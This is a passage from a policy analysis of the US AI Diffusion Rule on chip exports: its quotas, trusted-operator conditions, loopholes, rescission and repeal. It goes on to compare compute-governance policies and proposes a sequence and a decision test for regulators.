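The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most complete attempt to combine the three functions. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement for buyers who met certain conditions. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In the text of the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to Chinese companies that had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It wanted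 worldwide licensing partly for "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips.

The rule set its limits in TPP. At an H100's TPP of about 15,800, the quota for an ordinary country was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the main limits in numbers of chips. About 120 countries faced caps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

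| Buyer | Chips allowed | What the buyer or seller had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Companies based in 18 exempt allies and partners | No limit within those countries | A promise not to pass chips on, sent to BIS for totals of about 16,000 H100s |
| Small buyers in capped countries | About 1,700 H100s a year each, outside the national quota | A certificate that the buyer was within the limit |
| Other buyers in capped countries | A share of 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement | A licence application with a purchase order |
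| National trusted operators | 40,000 H100s per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Chip counts, customer lists and security measures |
| Universal trusted operators, based in the United States or an exempt country | 7% of the company's AI compute in any one capped country and 25% in all of them | Chip counts, notice of new sites and security measures |
| Buyers in China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | Almost none | A licence application that BIS would normally refuse |

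American operators also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. An operator with a million H100s could have placed at most 70,000 in Malaysia. To add another 10,000 there, it would have needed about 143,000 more chips worldwide.

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company wanted 60,000 H100s. The national quota was too small, even if no other Malaysian company bought any. As a national trusted operator, the company could have had that many by the second quarter of 2025, and more than six times the national quota by 2027. According to the legal text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), it would have had to:

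- report its chips to BIS twice a year and list its customers;
- show that it could verify that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers;
- open its records and sites to review;
- remove advanced Chinese AI chips and network equipment from its supply chain;
- pass an outside security assessment every year.

If the company broke these terms, BIS could revoke its trusted status, in one country or worldwide, and refuse it further chips. This was a serious threat because the limits were rising. An operator that lost its status in early 2026, with the full 120,000 H100s it was allowed, would have lost the chance to add 200,000 more. By 2027, an operator already at the maximum would have lost little except access to replacements, since the rule did not take away installed chips.

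The design also had gaps. Thirty companies could each have bought 1,700 chips without using any of the national quota, and their combined 51,000 would have exceeded it. BIS tried to prevent this by adding together the purchases of companies with the same ultimate owner and barring sales through distributors, but a smuggler could have hidden common ownership. Lost, broken and resold chips stopped counting towards the quotas, so an operator could have diverted chips, reported them as broken and bought more in their place. Trusted operators, however, had to follow disposal procedures that BIS could verify.

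BIS set the limits for national trusted operators about a year behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The limits relied on a forecast three years ahead and may have been too generous. Even the ordinary national quota, if one company held all of it, would have allowed 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 35% of peak speed. Kaplan later disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that the quota would have left countries closer to the frontier than BIS intended.

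### Objections and the end of the rule

Harithas (2025), an analyst at CSIS, called the rule a "sweeping, interventionist framework" that dictated how many chips buyers could have, where they could install them and how they had to secure them. Nvidia called the rule misguided. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the caps would push countries towards Chinese suppliers.

Partner governments objected to being ranked. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the exempt list, so Poland and Portugal faced caps while Germany and Spain did not, even though goods move freely within the EU. Switzerland, Israel and India also faced caps.

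Small buyers had little reason to complain about paperwork, since the White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to stay under the 1,700-chip limit. Governments that wanted a national AI industry had more reason to complain, because their quota was fixed until 2027 while the computing power chipmakers sold was growing 2.5-fold a year.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists the guidance that BIS issued the same day on diversion, on chips used to train AI models and on China's own advanced chips. The guidance gave sellers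 warnings, but BIS gave up the regular reports that the rule would have required. That week Reuters reported a preliminary deal to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, ten times the rule's three-year quota for the country.

The rule remained on the books, unenforced, for another 18 months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply. In November 2025 Senator Warren asked the Government Accountability Office whether the press release announcing the rescission was a rule, which BIS would have had to submit to Congress. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026)).

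The delay also cast doubt on an older control. Since 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether it still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). For more than a year, a seller could have claimed to be unsure about one of the main rules against buying chips through a front company.

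In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception for companies that make or store chips, as well as its authority over foreign-made chips bound for any country. BIS dropped the quotas that a foreign company could raise by reporting, and the new reporting exemption is only for American companies. The Diffusion Rule failed politically and was never enforced, so its history provides no evidence on whether operators would have reported honestly in return for chips.

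### The main policies compared

The table marks what each policy provided for on paper.

| Policy | Visibility | Allocation | Enforcement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Where chips went after sale |
| US chip controls, October 2023 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rented chips |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | Power to stop a training run |
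| US cloud customer checks, proposed January 2024 | Yes | No | Partly | A final rule |
| Public compute in the US and UK | Partly | Yes | Partly | Public accounts of how users spent the compute |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Who owns large clusters |
| US trusted data centres, October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Operators that did not apply |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anyone to enforce it |
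| California's SB 53, in force 2026 | Partly | No | Yes | Information about chips |
| US licences for H200-class chips to China, January 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Independent checks after delivery |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Partly | Yes | Partly | An estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent |

Executive Order 14110 is the clearest case of reporting without power to act. If a developer had told BIS that it was about to start a dangerous training run, the order would have given BIS no way to stop it. Congress might still have passed a law in response to the reports, but the order lasted less than 15 months. Under the EU AI Act, officials can impose fines and restrict a model, but the reports they receive contain little information about chips.

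Under the 2022 and 2023 chip controls, BIS could refuse a sale to China but knew little about what happened to chips sold elsewhere, so it closed each gap only after buyers had found it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The rule came more than a year after the first official inspection of Megaspeed.

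Public compute programmes know who their users are and how many hours they use, but none of the five compared earlier appears to publish how much goes to safety or defence. A programme could therefore claim to favour protective technology while using most of its compute for something else. This gap is the easiest to close because the operators already have the records.

Both Executive Order 14110 and the Diffusion Rule came from the executive branch, and the next president undid both without a vote in Congress. A foreign company deciding whether to spend money on meeting security standards in return for chips would have had good reason to doubt that the offer would last.

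### How one function can weaken another

Denying access to compute can push users to providers that officials cannot monitor. Suppose Chinese companies rent 10,000 chips abroad, 8,000 from providers that report their customers and 2,000 from providers that do not. A ban cuts off the 8,000, and the companies replace 3,000 of them through providers that do not report. They now have half as many chips as before, but officials can see none of them. The ban is worthwhile if reducing the companies' compute matters more than the information officials lose. Because BIS reviews licence applications under the November rule case by case, it can limit this loss by granting licences to providers that disclose what their Chinese customers do.

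Renting through intermediaries already makes customers hard to identify. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. Denial can also improve visibility if it worries a local government. For example, Malaysia is preparing an advisory for data centre operators because the United States targeted companies there.

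Penalties can discourage disclosure. Exyte was fined for violations it had reported itself, which may have made other exporters less willing to report theirs. The Diffusion Rule would have had the same problem. It required a trusted operator to tell BIS if it failed to meet any requirement, and the operator could lose its status for any failure. An operator that discovered 50 missing chips would have risked its access to 200,000 more by reporting them. BIS's general leniency toward voluntary disclosure might have helped, but the rule itself did not guarantee leniency.

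Access to compute can also be used to reward reporting. In the earlier example, an honest report cost a company $51 million on average, so a benefit worth that much would remove the reason to stay silent, even without a fine. At $3 an hour per chip, $51 million would buy the use of about 1,900 H100s for a year. Officials would have to check the reports before granting the access, as with any reward for reporting.

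### A sequence for building a regime

1. **Count chips at the source.** Chipmakers, server makers and customs offices already keep the records. Officials should start here because chips sold before the count are the hardest to trace later.
2. **Trade access for reports.** Export licences and public compute can carry the same reporting form, so that officials can compare the answers.
3. **Check a sample.** Inspectors should choose which chips to see, and compare buyers' records with those of suppliers.
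4. **Limit particular companies.** A cap on research compute should wait until auditors can measure it, since an error of a few per cent could stretch it a long way.

Legislators should start work on the power to halt a run or refuse a buyer during the first step, even though officials may not use it until much later. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, so a government that waited for alarming reports before asking for powers would probably get them too late. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale compute from any controls and periodically review the list of controlled technologies. Both limits are sensible, since a reporting system that covered every university laboratory would take staff away from monitoring the largest clusters.

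### When to act on incomplete information

A government will sometimes have to act before it has finished these steps. A simple test is whether

q × H > W

where q is the chance that acting now prevents the harm, H is the size of the harm and W is the cost of acting. A week's halt to a run on 37,000 H100s costs about $19 million. If the possible harm is $50 billion, the halt is worthwhile when q is above 0.04%.

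That test is too easy to pass, because an official can justify almost any halt by imagining a large enough disaster. Most abuse would be prevented if the official also had to have specific evidence about the run or buyer and show that better information would likely arrive too late. If a developer can show its safety tests within two days, the regulator can wait when the run has three weeks left, but if the run ends tomorrow, the regulator should halt it and then look at the tests.

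The action should also be easy to reverse. A one-week halt ends by itself, while a licence requirement for five countries has no end date and affects many companies that nobody suspects. BIS should have either estimated how much diversion the requirement would prevent before imposing it or given it an expiry date.

Megaspeed was a better candidate for early action. It kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the Commerce Department did not list it for another 17 months. BIS can issue a temporary denial order, which lasts up to 180 days and requires evidence that a violation is imminent. It is unclear whether officials had enough evidence in June 2025. An order would have stopped all sellers of US-controlled chips, not only Nvidia, from supplying Megaspeed while inspectors opened the remaining boxes. If every chip had been there, BIS could have lifted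 the order early, and Megaspeed would have lost at most six months of deliveries.
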